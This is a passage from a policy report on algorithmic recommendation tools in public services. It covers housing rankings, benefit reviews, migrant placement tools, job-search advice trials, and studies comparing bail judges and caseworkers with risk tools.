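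Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, set out the mathematics of such rankings. In their model, an agency sorts people into categories and serves the highest category first, then the next, until the budget runs out. If it runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has an equal chance of getting one of the remaining places:

*chance in the category where places run out = places left after serving higher categories ÷ people in that category*

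When a service gives places to everyone in the highest category before moving to the next, people in the lower categories may have no chance of getting one. Suppose 200 people are waiting for 40 flats, and a questionnaire puts 30 of them in the high-need category, 50 in the medium and 120 in the low. All 30 high-need people get flats. The other ten flats go to the medium category, where each person has a 20 per cent chance, and nobody in the low category gets one.

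If five more high-need people join the list, only five flats remain for the medium category, and each person's chance there falls to 10 per cent, even though their needs, their scores and the tool haven't changed. If instead the agency loses ten flats, the original 30 high-need people take all the remaining ones, and the chance in the medium category falls to zero.

The label on a person's file can therefore mislead. A caseworker may recommend supported housing for a medium-need person, and everyone may agree, but that person still gets no flat when only 30 are available. The effective cutoff depends on supply and on who else is waiting, neither of which the caseworker controls.

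A different distribution rule would spread the flats more widely. In Moon and Guha's weighted approach, each category gets a fixed share. If the agency reserved half of the 40 flats for the high category, 30 per cent for the medium and 20 per cent for the low, the results would be:

| Category | People | Chance under strict ranking | Chance with reserved shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need | 30 | 100% | 67% |
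| Medium need | 50 | 20% | 24% |
| Low need | 120 | 0% | 7% |

Reserved shares give everyone some chance, but ten high-need people would go without a flat. An agency trying to prevent deaths on the street could reasonably prefer the strict ranking. Both rules can use the same assessments, so the agency's choice between them determines how binding an assessment is.

Scarcity can also widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose the 200 people form two groups of 100. The first has 20 people in the high category and 30 in the medium; the second has 10 and 20. With 80 flats, strict ranking would house 50 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. With 30 flats, it would house 20 and 10 per cent, a ratio of 2 to 1. Moon and Guha show that, depending on how groups are spread across the categories, this ratio can grow without limit as places become scarcer.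 The absolute gap can shrink at the same time, as it does here, from 20 percentage points to 10.

These results follow from the rule itself, so they don't need an experiment. A city that allocates flats strictly from the top of a list will turn away everyone below some point on it. How closely real cities keep to their lists has to be studied, because caseworkers may skip someone they cannot find, a landlord may refuse an applicant, or a person may turn down a flat. The more often this happens, the less the ranking determines who gets housing.

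### Cases that never reach a desk

A tool can also determine who bears a burden before an official records any decision. The British Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, get a Targeted Case Review. In these reviews, staff check whether the claimant is receiving the right amount.

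According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says its staff will always make the decisions on cases selected for review. That may be true of decisions about payments. But the review is itself a burden, so for a claimant whose payments turn out to be correct, the selection was the allocation decision.

Reviews find a payment error in 21 per cent of cases, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited by IBTimes UK. Judging whether the department chooses claims badly requires knowing how common errors are among all claims. If 10 per cent of all claims contained an error, reviews would be finding errors about twice as often as random checks would. If 21 per cent did, selection would be no better than chance. The figure describes the review programme in general, so it doesn't measure the new model's performance.

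The department says the reviews have saved taxpayers £1.7 billion. That is a strong reason to hold them, but the savings are not evidence about the model. A fair trial would compare the claims the model selects with a random sample and with claims chosen by the existing method. The random sample would also reveal errors among people the model rates as low-risk. Without it, staff would find errors mainly in the claims the model selected, and the department might wrongly conclude that the other claims were sound.

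Whether the model's suggestions are de facto allocations depends on whether an official can refuse to open a review the model suggests, and whether she can open one on a claim it did not suggest. An official who picks from a list of suggested claims may have a real choice, but if each claim reaches her queue with a review already under way, she can use her discretion only after the claimant has begun to bear the burden of the review.

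The Home Office makes a similar defence of IPIC, saying it only recommends which cases a caseworker should prioritise. Before IPIC, staff spent time searching for the next suitable case. Now the rules select a pool of records, managers narrow it with filters, and the tool lists the results in order of priority. Caseworkers can reject any case they see, but they have less reason to consider cases they aren't shown. Setting priorities is a normal part of running an enforcement agency, but it affects who faces removal this month, so calling a tool a prioritisation aid does not show that it leaves outcomes undecided.

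### Options missing from the screen

Software can also make it hard for officials to depart from guidance by leaving out the option they want. In the United States, staff who make the first decision on claims for federal disability benefits must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. Its screens and compulsory fields take them through the five steps that the regulations require. It then produces the written explanation that judges see if the claimant challenges the decision.

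Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that this design can keep examiners from using reasoning that the law allows. If the screens make an argument hard to enter, examiners will rarely use it. It then won't appear in the explanation, and a judge will have no reason to ask why it is missing. An official could disagree with the software but be unable to record her disagreement in the file.

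Talbert's main example is a change in version 9.0 of eCAT. The Social Security Administration, which runs the benefits, altered the software so that examiners could not inadvertently base a decision on Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00. Talbert treats this as evidence that the agency can change how a regulation works by reconfiguring software. It clearly can, but the word "inadvertently" suggests that examiners were applying the rule by mistake and the agency stopped them. The example would support his argument better if examiners had been using the rule correctly. His essay is an opinion piece and does not identify a claimant who lost a benefit because eCAT left no room for a valid argument.

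Privacy International reports that the Home Office's tool for ankle tags could recommend the tag or the handheld device, but not an end to electronic monitoring. According to the training materials, caseworkers should consider whether monitoring was proportionate at all. Yet the review form included ready-made wording that the tool had already taken proportionality into account, and it had no standard text for removing monitoring. A caseworker who thought the person should not be monitored would have had to write their own text.

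A migrant, or more realistically a lawyer, could also write to the Home Office and ask it to reconsider the monitoring altogether. Privacy International argues that people without a lawyer may not know to do this and would get only the regular three-monthly review. It adds that those reviews rarely ended the monitoring. This could be because the form discouraged ending it, or because most of the monitoring was justified.

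It is unclear whether the Home Office still uses the tool. The department said it had stopped in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that the tool made the work more efficient. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 Home Office letter that mentions a recommendation from an automated support tool in one person's case.

The best evidence on what happens when a tool omits an option is the drop in releases after ICE's risk tool stopped recommending release. Officers could still release detainees, so the change removed only a recommendation, not an outcome, as Talbert describes it. That makes the drop more notable, although the new flight-risk scores may account for part of it.

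### How a tool tightens after launch

An agency can introduce a tool as advice and later make it nearly binding without ever deciding to. In a hypothetical employment office, caseworkers at first depart from a new tool's recommendations in 100 cases a month. In the spring, the agency adds a box asking for the reason for each departure, because it wants to improve the tool, and departures fall to 80. In the autumn, a manager adds departures to the monthly performance report, and they fall to 60. The next year, the office loses two caseworkers, nobody has time to question its recommendations, and departures fall to 30.

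Only 30 departures are left, and the influence rate has risen from zero to 70 per cent. No single change stopped more than half of the departures, and each had an ordinary justification. These numbers are invented, and real effects could overlap, since the caseworkers put off by the box might be the same ones who would have worried about the report. But an agency that examined only the latest change would underestimate how much discretion its staff had lost since the launch.

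IPIC grew in this piecemeal way. The Home Office piloted it in 2016 and tested a live version in October 2018, each time with three sets of rules. It has added more since 2019, and Privacy International reports that their features differ and were introduced at different times. Only some let caseworkers put a recommendation on hold, and several give staff longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance. A review of the 2016 pilot would therefore not show how easily a caseworker can depart from a recommendation today.

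A working rule can also start to affect far more people without being changed. Sweden's duty to record a reason for departing from a recommendation of Job Search Assistance hardly mattered at first, because the tool seldom recommended that option. After the agency raised its cutoffs in September 2022, the duty applied to thousands of decisions.

Tools do not always restrict staff discretion, however. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied child-protection teams that decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, a risk score from 1 to 20 could be displayed in morning sessions but not afternoon ones. The study compared how decisions changed in the two sessions, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023.

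Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, and more likely to assign the cases they did take on to a less intrusive track. It had no such effect on higher-risk reports. The effects were small, concentrated in the first months, and then faded. Following the score was optional, and it did not become a rule in this county as teams got used to the tool.

The fading may also have occurred because some caseworkers attended both morning and afternoon sessions. They could have learned from the morning scores which families were scored as low-risk and applied this in the afternoon, which would have made the two sessions more alike even if the tool's influence had not declined. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that officials inevitably defer more to a tool the longer they use it. If a tool does become binding, the cause may be a new target or a heavier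 caseload rather than habit.

Very little research separates the effects of these causes. The ICE study comes closest to measuring the effect of a change in the available recommendations, and the effect of fixed supply follows from arithmetic. For approval rules, required reasons, targets and caseloads, the evidence shows that these conditions exist, or that someone alleges they do, but not how many decisions they change.

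A rule requiring caseworkers to give reasons would be the easiest to test. An agency could randomly assign its caseworkers to three groups: one that must explain only the recommendations it rejects, one that must explain every decision to accept or reject, and one that need not explain any. If the first group accepted more recommendations than the other two, the likely cause would be the extra work of rejecting one. If the second group also made better decisions than the third, the agency would have a reason to ask everyone to explain both acceptances and rejections.

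## How do the people being allocated respond?

Some public services show a recommendation to the recipient rather than to an official. An older American choosing drug insurance may see a list of plans with three marked as recommended, and then pick one herself. She can ignore the recommendations without penalty. In Switzerland, an officer sees the canton recommended for a refugee and decides the placement, so the refugee can respond only to the officer's decision.

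Researchers have run large experiments with recipients who get the algorithm's advice themselves. When the advice goes to an official instead, most of the evidence is about procedures rather than how recipients react to them.

### Choosing a drug plan

Medicare Part D is a public programme in the United States that subsidises private insurance for prescription drugs, mainly for people over 65. Members can change plans every autumn, but only about 10 per cent do so in a typical year. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tested whether an online tool would help them choose. In late 2016, when Californians had 22 plans to pick from, they randomly assigned 1,185 patients of a medical group to one of three versions of a website:

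- The control group (384 people) got links to existing help, such as Medicare's own plan finder.
- The information group (391) got a list of all the plans, with each person's estimated costs and the official quality rating in stars.
- The recommendation group (410) got the same list with a score out of 100 for each plan, and the three highest-scoring plans carried the label "recommended for you".

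The score combined each plan's estimated cost and star rating, both already on the screen. It therefore added no new information about the plans, only a judgement about how much more it is worth paying for an extra star. Both lists put the highest-scoring plans first, so the order cannot explain any difference between the two groups.

In the control group, 28 per cent switched plans. Information alone raised this share by 1 percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while the recommendation raised it by 8 points. The difference between the two effects is less certain, because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

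People in the recommendation group were 8 percentage points more likely than the control group to spend over an hour on the choice, and their new plans cut their expected costs by $94 more, so they were not just clicking on the first suggestion.

Bundorf and colleagues also calculate a "persuasion rate", which is similar to an influence rate. Of the people who would not otherwise have chosen one of the three recommended plans, about 12 per cent did so after using the tool. Kentucky's recommendation changed about 22 per cent of the bail decisions that would have gone against it, and Swiss placement officers almost always deferred to theirs. Even the 12 per cent may be too high, because the underlying estimate is imprecise and could be zero. Nearly as many people chose those three plans when shown the list without labels. The labels may have prompted people to reconsider their current plan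 more than they steered them towards particular new ones.

The researchers worry that such a tool can change what people want as well as what they know. Two people with the same prescriptions get the same scores, even if only one of them would pay more for good customer service. A tool could instead learn from the choices of similar people, but it would then pass on their mistakes. This is a serious drawback because earlier research has found that many people choose drug plans badly.

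### Who uses the advice

The researchers invited 29,451 patients and offered a $50 gift certificate for taking part, but only 4 per cent enrolled. The enrolment rate among eligible patients was probably higher, because the medical group's records did not show who had the right kind of drug plan. Those who enrolled were younger, had higher incomes, were more likely to be white and used their online medical records more than those who did not.

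About 80 per cent of those who enrolled used the website. Even without the tool, these users would have been 17 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who enrolled but never logged in. Much of the advice therefore went to people who were already shopping around.

Bundorf and colleagues then used the trial results to predict how strongly each invited person would have responded to the tool. The people with the largest predicted responses were the least likely to sign up. These predictions assume that people who ignored the invitation would have reacted like participants with similar characteristics, an assumption nobody can check. The pattern is still plausible because someone who finds insurance confusing may also be put off by a website about it.

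An agency that only offers advice may therefore widen the gap between confident and less confident recipients. SIEPR's *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?* estimates that the tool could save Medicare members as much as $680 million if the government rolled it out broadly. Saving that much would presumably require many people who ignored this invitation to accept another.

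Agencies can avoid part of this problem by putting advice where people already go. Sweden's employment service did so on Platsbanken, its online job board, which carries almost every vacancy in the country. *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) describes a trial in which users did not have to sign up. For each user, the software found others who had opened the same job advertisements and recommended what else they had opened. It showed these recommendations to a random group of the site's 1.9 million users between April 2021 and March 2022.

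Users who got a list clicked on the recommended vacancies 44 per cent more often and on other vacancies 1 per cent less often. Their total clicks rose by only 0.4 per cent, so the lists mostly changed which vacancies people looked at. Within six months, their employment was 0.65 per cent higher than the control group's. If 500 out of 1,000 people would have had a job without the lists, about three more would have one with them. The gain per person is small, but showing the lists to another user costs little.

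The effect of recommendations on where people found work was twice as large for young, unemployed and less educated users. People who might never have signed up for a trial could benefit because the list appeared automatically. But the software made recommendations only to users who had opened at least three different vacancies in the previous 30 days, so people who had given up looking got none.

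Advice can also help people who have been out of work for a long time. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice during Online Job Search?*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026) added suggestions of suitable occupations to an online search tool for this group. The suggestions made people much more likely to find stable jobs, especially those who had been unemployed longest. More of them also found work in the occupations the tool had recommended.

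### When many people get the same advice

Advice that helps one jobseeker can lose its value when many others receive it, because a job goes to only one applicant. Drug plans differ because many people can choose the same one.

Suppose 100 shop assistants are looking for work and there are 20 vacancies in shops. Warehouses have 15 vacancies and only 20 applicants. Each person applies in one occupation, and employers fill every vacancy. A tool now advises some of the shop assistants to try warehouses:

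| Shop assistants who switch | Chance of a shop job | Chance of a warehouse job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 21% | 60% |
| 30 | 29% | 30% |
| 40 | 33% | 25% |

If five people take the advice, it triples their chance of a job. If 30 take it, they do hardly better than those who stay put, and if 40 take it, they do worse. In every case 35 people find work, so the advice changes only which people get the jobs. In real labour markets the total can rise, because good advice can fill a vacancy that would have stayed open.

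The example also shows why freedom to ignore a recommendation does not protect everyone. When 40 shop assistants switch, the original warehouse applicants' chance of a job drops from 75 to 25 per cent. These applicants may never have seen a recommendation, so they have nothing to refuse. The shop assistants can ignore the advice, but they can't tell how many others have received it.

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect across Denmark. In March 2019, the researchers randomly divided all 92,098 recipients of unemployment insurance in the country into groups. Recipients had to log in to the employment service's website at least once a week, so take-up was much less of a problem than in the Medicare trial.

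Some jobseekers saw the number of vacancies within 50 kilometres in the occupations they had already listed. Others saw up to three alternative occupations, which the software chose from those that unemployed people from the same occupation had most often moved into. A third group saw both, and the control group saw only general information about the website.

The researchers also varied how common the advice was in each area:

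| Municipalities | Share of jobseekers who got advice | Jobseekers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10,100 |
| 44 | 60% | 45,232 |
| 44 | 90% | 36,766 |

Because people look for work outside their own municipality, the researchers measured local coverage as the share of jobseekers in the person's municipality and all bordering ones who had advice.

Job seekers who saw alternative occupations applied for more jobs in them, while those who saw vacancy numbers concentrated more on the occupations they had already listed. Those who saw both did not clearly broaden or narrow their search, probably because the two kinds of advice had opposite effects.

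In areas where fewer than half of jobseekers got advice, either kind of advice on its own raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5 per cent over the following year. In areas where more than three-quarters got it, recipients' hours and earnings were about the same as the control group's. The average effect across the whole country was small, which hid this difference between areas.

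The job applications suggest that this happened because people with similar search profiles got similar advice, so in areas with high coverage they competed with one another. Jobseekers without advice did not lose out overall and, like the shop assistants who stayed put in the example, may have gained slightly as others moved to different occupations.

The estimate for low coverage deserves some caution. No municipality gave advice to between 1 and 59 per cent of its jobseekers, so people who received advice were in a low-coverage area only if they lived next to one of the ten municipalities that gave none. The gain of 8.5 to 9.5 per cent therefore comes from those areas. Random assignment makes it unlikely that they differed much from the rest of the country, but including municipalities with 20 or 40 per cent coverage would have tested the effect more directly.

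The result still matters for any employment service planning a pilot. A service that advised a tenth of jobseekers might find a large gain, extend the advice to everyone and see the gain disappear. The pilot would have correctly measured the effect of advising a few jobseekers, but the service would have used it to predict the effect of advising all of them.

Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice only to those who benefit most. Suggesting alternative occupations mainly helped people whose original occupation had poor prospects, while showing vacancy numbers mainly helped those whose occupation had many openings. But if advice works only when some people go without it, deciding who gets it becomes an allocation decision too. An agency would need a reason for withholding it from a particular jobseeker, even though sending it would cost almost nothing.

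### Why the Swedish job board was less crowded

The Swedish trial found little crowding, although its recommendations were available on a national job board. Le Barbanchon and colleagues randomised vacancies as well as users, so they could compare recommended jobs with similar jobs that the software never recommended. They found that showing a user a vacancy raised employment in that job by about 2 per cent, and split the effect into three parts:

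*3.1% from extra applications − 1% because the extra jobs were harder to get − 0.05% from competition = about 2%*

Competition therefore took away very little of the gain. A likely reason is that each Swedish user got a personal list of vacancies, while Danish jobseekers with the same occupation got suggestions from the same short list. The Swedish recommendations also worked better for vacancies that attracted fewer clicks from other users, and recommending such vacancies is one way to spread jobseekers out.

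Another possible reason is that the Swedish lists had less effect on what people did. They raised employment by less than 1 per cent, and people who hardly change their plans are unlikely to crowd one another out. The Danish advice had a much larger effect where coverage was low, so the effect had further to fall as coverage rose. No trial has compared personal lists with shared ones in the same labour market, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the design. The Swedish figures also come from a preliminary version of the paper.

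An employment service that wants to advise everyone should probably still avoid giving them all the same suggestion. In the warehouse example, it could suggest warehouse work to some shop assistants, care work to others and nothing to the rest. It would then work much like a matching tool, except that nobody has to follow its suggestions.

### Advice for immigrants to Canada

In Canada, the developers of GeoMatch wanted to let economic migrants, who move mainly for work, use the tool themselves and enter their own preferences about where to live, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *How Can New AI Tools Improve Integration and Resettlement Outcomes for Migrants*.

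Alajak and colleagues describe the Canadian version as a nudging tool, meant to overcome newcomers' "biased preferences" for well-known places such as big cities. This description fits some newcomers. A nurse may choose Toronto because she hasn't heard of a smaller city where she would earn more, and she may be grateful for the suggestion. Another nurse may know about the smaller city and still prefer Toronto because her cousins live there. If the tool ranked places only by expected earnings, it would treat both choices as the same mistake. Letting newcomers enter their preferences should help, provided those preferences can change the ranking.

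None of these accounts reports how many immigrants used the tool or settled where it suggested. The Immigration Policy Lab, which developed GeoMatch, promises in *Matching People and Places* to evaluate its pilots and publish the results. A useful evaluation would compare newcomers who got suggestions with a similar group who got none.

It should also look for crowding. When GeoMatch places refugees, it accounts for how many places each region has left. When a tool advises people who choose freely, its designers can't be sure how many will follow the advice. If it recommended the same medium-sized city to every newly arrived electrician, the city might soon have more electricians than it needed.

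### When the official gets the recommendation

There is little evidence of what refugees placed with GeoMatch think of it. Alajak and colleagues relied on official documents and acknowledge that refugees' voices are absent from their study. Stanford Impact Labs reports a very positive reception, but from resettlement agencies. One employee with 22 years' experience compared the software to *The Jetsons* and the old way of working to *The Flintstones*. Her opinion is good evidence that the tool makes the work easier, but it does not show whether families were happy with the towns they were sent to.

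The Swiss trial does not show how refugees respond to the tool either, because they did not know whether GeoMatch or a random draw had placed them. Keeping this from them made the employment results more reliable.

When an agency points out that recipients accepted what they were offered, how much this shows depends on the consequences of refusing. Suppose an employment service offers a course to 100 jobseekers, and 70 of them want it. If there is no penalty for refusing, 70 accept. If refusing could mean losing benefits, perhaps 25 of the other 30 accept too, and the acceptance rate rises to 95 per cent even though the course is no more popular. As with officials' adherence rates, a high acceptance rate may not show what people would have done if they had felt free to choose.

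Participants in the Medicare trial had close to a free choice. They could see all 22 plans on the screen, with their current plan marked, and could keep it without giving a reason.

Refugees in the Netherlands have much less room to choose. They depend on the reception agency (COA) and the municipalities for housing. The COA employee who interviews a refugee records ties such as a cousin in a particular region, but GeoMatch's suggestions arrive only after the interview, so the refugee cannot respond to them during it. The decision-maker who picks the final region takes no direct input from the refugee and can override family or community ties even if the employee has argued for them.

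She may also not know a computer was involved. COA's website explains in a few sentences that its system estimates a person's chances of finding work in different regions. Alajak and colleagues found little there about how the system uses personal data or whether refugees can opt out, and no clear instructions for staff on how to explain it. They conclude that refugees cannot give meaningful consent.

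That conclusion seems right for the tool, but refugees lacked a choice before GeoMatch. Before 2016, the Netherlands typically assigned them to municipalities according to population, without considering their job prospects. After that, COA staff recommended a region themselves. A refugee who turned down a placement under either system would still have needed somewhere to live. GeoMatch has added a step that is harder for her to question, but removing it would not let her choose freely where to live.

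Some refugees respond later by moving, perhaps because they disliked the original placement or because they found a job or a partner elsewhere. Researchers could use a follow-up survey to ask why people moved and whether they would have chosen another region at the start. Comparing the answers of refugees placed with and without the tool would be a first step towards finding out how it affects them.

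### Refusing a programme in Sweden

Swedish jobseekers know more about the tool that profiles them. When they register, the employment service tells them that it will use their answers for statistical profiling and that the result is an important input to the caseworker's decision.

According to Rambjer, if a jobseeker objects to a programme, the caseworker first considers whether her reasons affect the assessment of her job prospects or her eligibility for the programme. If she will start a job or a course of study within 90 days, for example, she is normally ineligible and the caseworker can drop the programme. If the caseworker is not persuaded and the jobseeker keeps refusing, she risks a sanction from the agency's monitoring unit.

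This gives the jobseeker a real chance to correct a mistake. A caseworker who learns that she has a job offer may change the decision, and the official who judged her reasons does not also decide the penalty. But she has to make her case to the caseworker who proposed the programme, and she cannot know in advance whether the monitoring unit will excuse her.

There is a reasonable argument for a penalty, since taxpayers fund both the benefits and the programmes, and some people may turn down help that would get them back to work sooner. But pressure may make the help less effective. Altmann and colleagues cite van der Klaauw and Vethaak (2022), who found that requiring jobseekers to search more broadly may even reduce their chances of finding work. In the Danish trial, by contrast, people could ignore the suggested occupations, and the advice helped them as long as not too many others received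 it. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the requirement caused the difference in results, but they are a reason not to assume that making good advice compulsory makes it more useful.

Because Swedish jobseekers can face a sanction for refusing a programme, the number who accept one is a poor measure of how many want it. The agency could learn more by asking people at registration what help they would like, before they hear the tool's recommendation. If many who had asked to search alone later accepted a programme, the agency could ask whether the caseworker had persuaded them or they had worried about a sanction.

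The refusal procedure also helps only people who want less than the agency has offered. Most jobseekers in 2022 were recommended Independent Search. A jobseeker who wanted a vocational course instead had no programme to refuse, and could only try to persuade a caseworker to offer her the course.

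## Do officials' departures improve the outcome?

Suppose the caseworker gives that jobseeker a vocational course, against the tool's recommendation, and six months later she has a job. This doesn't show that the override helped, because she might have found the same job without the course. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the caseworker had followed the tool.

Bail data have the same gap. A judge who releases 80 of 100 defendants learns how those 80 behave. A tool might have released a different 80, including some whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how those detained defendants would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who did worse than the researchers' tool could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether they assumed that all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released.

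Comparing detained defendants with released defendants who have similar records does not solve the problem. A judge may have detained someone for a reason the data omit, such as a threat to a witness, and that person would then be riskier than the records suggest.

### How random assignment helps

If courts assign cases to judges at random, every judge receives a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone, and the behavior of those defendants shows how the people stricter judges detain would probably have behaved if released.

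Suppose a researcher wants to know what would have happened if a tool had released the 80 per cent of defendants with the lowest risk scores. One judge releases 80 per cent of that low-scoring group, and 11 per cent of those she releases miss court or get arrested again. Another releases 90 per cent of the group, and 12 per cent of those released misbehave in the same way. Extending a straight line through these two points to full release gives the tool an estimated misconduct rate of about 13 per cent. A third judge releases 80 per cent of all her defendants, as the tool would, but chooses them herself, and 15 per cent misbehave, which is 2 percentage points worse than the tool's estimated rate.

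The comparison holds the release rate fixed to separate leniency from poor judgment of risk. A judge may agree with a tool's ranking of who is riskiest and override it only because she wants to release more people. The defendants she releases would then have the same misconduct rate as those the tool would release at her release rate. The two rates differ only if she ranks defendants differently from the tool.

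The method depends on the line continuing as expected beyond the most lenient judges. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, many judges released a large share of low-scoring defendants, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made worst-case and best-case assumptions about the rest, their main result hardly changed.

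### Bail judges against their tool

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the tool's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. Their decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than the tool's decisions would have at the same release rates.

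Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and an estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The first finding is much more certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second runs from roughly 40 to 97 per cent, so it may be an exaggeration to say that most judges do worse than random release.

The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 per cent, and it would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents, because about 15 of every 100 defendants would have misbehaved, compared with about 13 when judges released only 83 of them. If the estimate is right, the defendants whom judges detained were safer on average than those they released. But the estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the detained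 defendants may have been the riskier group.

The judges' priorities among kinds of misconduct, such as a possible focus on preventing violence, do not explain the result. The researchers repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and then weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With those weights, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool.

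### What the better judges did

About one judge in ten improved on the tool, and luck does not seem to explain it. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64, adjusted for statistical noise. The better judges did not override the tool less often than the others. They also did not differ clearly in experience, gender, race or political affiliation, although former police officers were less likely to be among them.

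Both groups of judges used the information in the risk score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the tool left out. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a strong indicator of risk. They also set money bail more often. The better judges more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment or an order to stay away from a victim. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

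The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions about unrelated defendants after someone awaiting trial was arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably, so the extra detentions seem to have done little to improve safety.

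A written report gave these judges some facts that the tool did not use, such as details of the charges, but they had little chance to learn more. They generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. An official who interviews someone at length might do better. Swedish caseworkers, who met with each jobseeker, offer a partial test of that idea.

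### Swedish caseworkers against theirs

Rambjer used the same method in Sweden, where the booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random. Her first measure is the share of people left to search alone who find full-time work within six months. That share should be high if a caseworker is good at spotting who can manage without help.

Caseworkers' selections were 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the tool's would have been if it had chosen the same number of people, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers chose more accurately than the tool. The gap arose because caseworkers sent some people to programmes who would have found work anyway, and left others to search alone who went on to struggle. It does not show that overrides kept 1.3 per cent of jobseekers out of work.

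Caseworkers still did better than random selection, by about half a point. This is the tool's 1.8-point advantage over random selection minus the caseworkers' shortfall against the tool. One sentence in Rambjer's paper describes the half-point as a loss, but her table also shows a gain.

The agency's own rules also made the tool worse at this task. Without the cutoffs that rose with time out of work, its score would have outperformed random selection by 2.8 points. Those cutoffs moved programme places towards people who had been unemployed for longer and away from newer jobseekers with poor prospects. That may be a sensible priority, but by this measure it reduced the tool's performance almost as much as the caseworkers' overrides did.

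When caseworkers overrode a recommendation of Job Search Assistance and left someone to search alone, they had to say why. The reasons make the average easier to interpret:

| Recorded reason | Cases | Share who found full-time work, against an average of 55.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Had a job or was about to start one | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Had good prospects, in the caseworker's view | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
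| Was already getting help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Was ineligible because of a seat on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32 points lower |

In the first two rows, the caseworkers knew something useful. Many of the other departures would count as mistakes by Rambjer's first measure, but the caseworkers were applying an eligibility rule, avoiding duplicate help or accepting a refusal, not predicting who would find work. Binding recommendations would have raised the caseworkers' score on that measure by sending people to a programme they had turned down or could not join.

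The table covers only one kind of override, so it cannot explain the whole 1.3-point gap. But it suggests that poor prediction is only part of the explanation, which is also Rambjer's interpretation.

### Did the overrides put more people in work?

Rambjer compares jobseekers who happened to meet caseworkers with high and low override rates. Those whose caseworker overrode the tool at the average rate were 1.4 percentage points less likely to have found full-time work within six months than those whose caseworker never overrode it. Caseworkers might have accepted a worse result on the first measure to give places to people who would gain more from them, but total employment should then have risen.

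By 12 months the gap was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Programmes keep people busy and so delay their job search, but Rambjer finds that most of the six-month loss came from whom caseworkers chose rather than how many people they sent. Some courses may take more than a year to help, and she cannot detect that with her data.

The overrides also changed which groups got places. The tool recommended a programme to 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden. Rambjer estimates that differences in job prospects justified only part of this gap. Caseworkers sent 15.3 per cent of immigrants and 12.7 per cent of people born in Sweden to programmes, which narrowed the gap from 9.5 to 2.6 percentage points.

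Natives did not benefit from the extra places, at least at first. With a caseworker who departed from the tool's recommendations at the average rate, they were about 1.6 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months, while immigrants' employment did not clearly change. Rambjer counts the more even distribution as a gain in fairness. That is reasonable if a place on a programme is valuable in itself, but less convincing if the place is meant to lead to a job.

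### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

The evidence from child protection is more favourable to officials. Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The original version predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years of an investigation, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff closed the case. It displayed the higher of the two risks as a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, staff had to investigate unless a supervisor approved an exception. Supervisors approved exceptions for 21 per cent of these children.

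For a long time after the launch, a fault made some of these scores wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) explains that the software often counted zero past records for families that had some, so the displayed scores tended to be too low. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could open the same records in the county's databases.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and Chouldechova confirmed the pattern with a statistical model that accounted for the displayed score and the details of each report. Staff were more likely to investigate when the score was too low. Newer staff seemed to compensate for the errors as well as experienced staff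 did, although their decisions generally matched the scores more closely.

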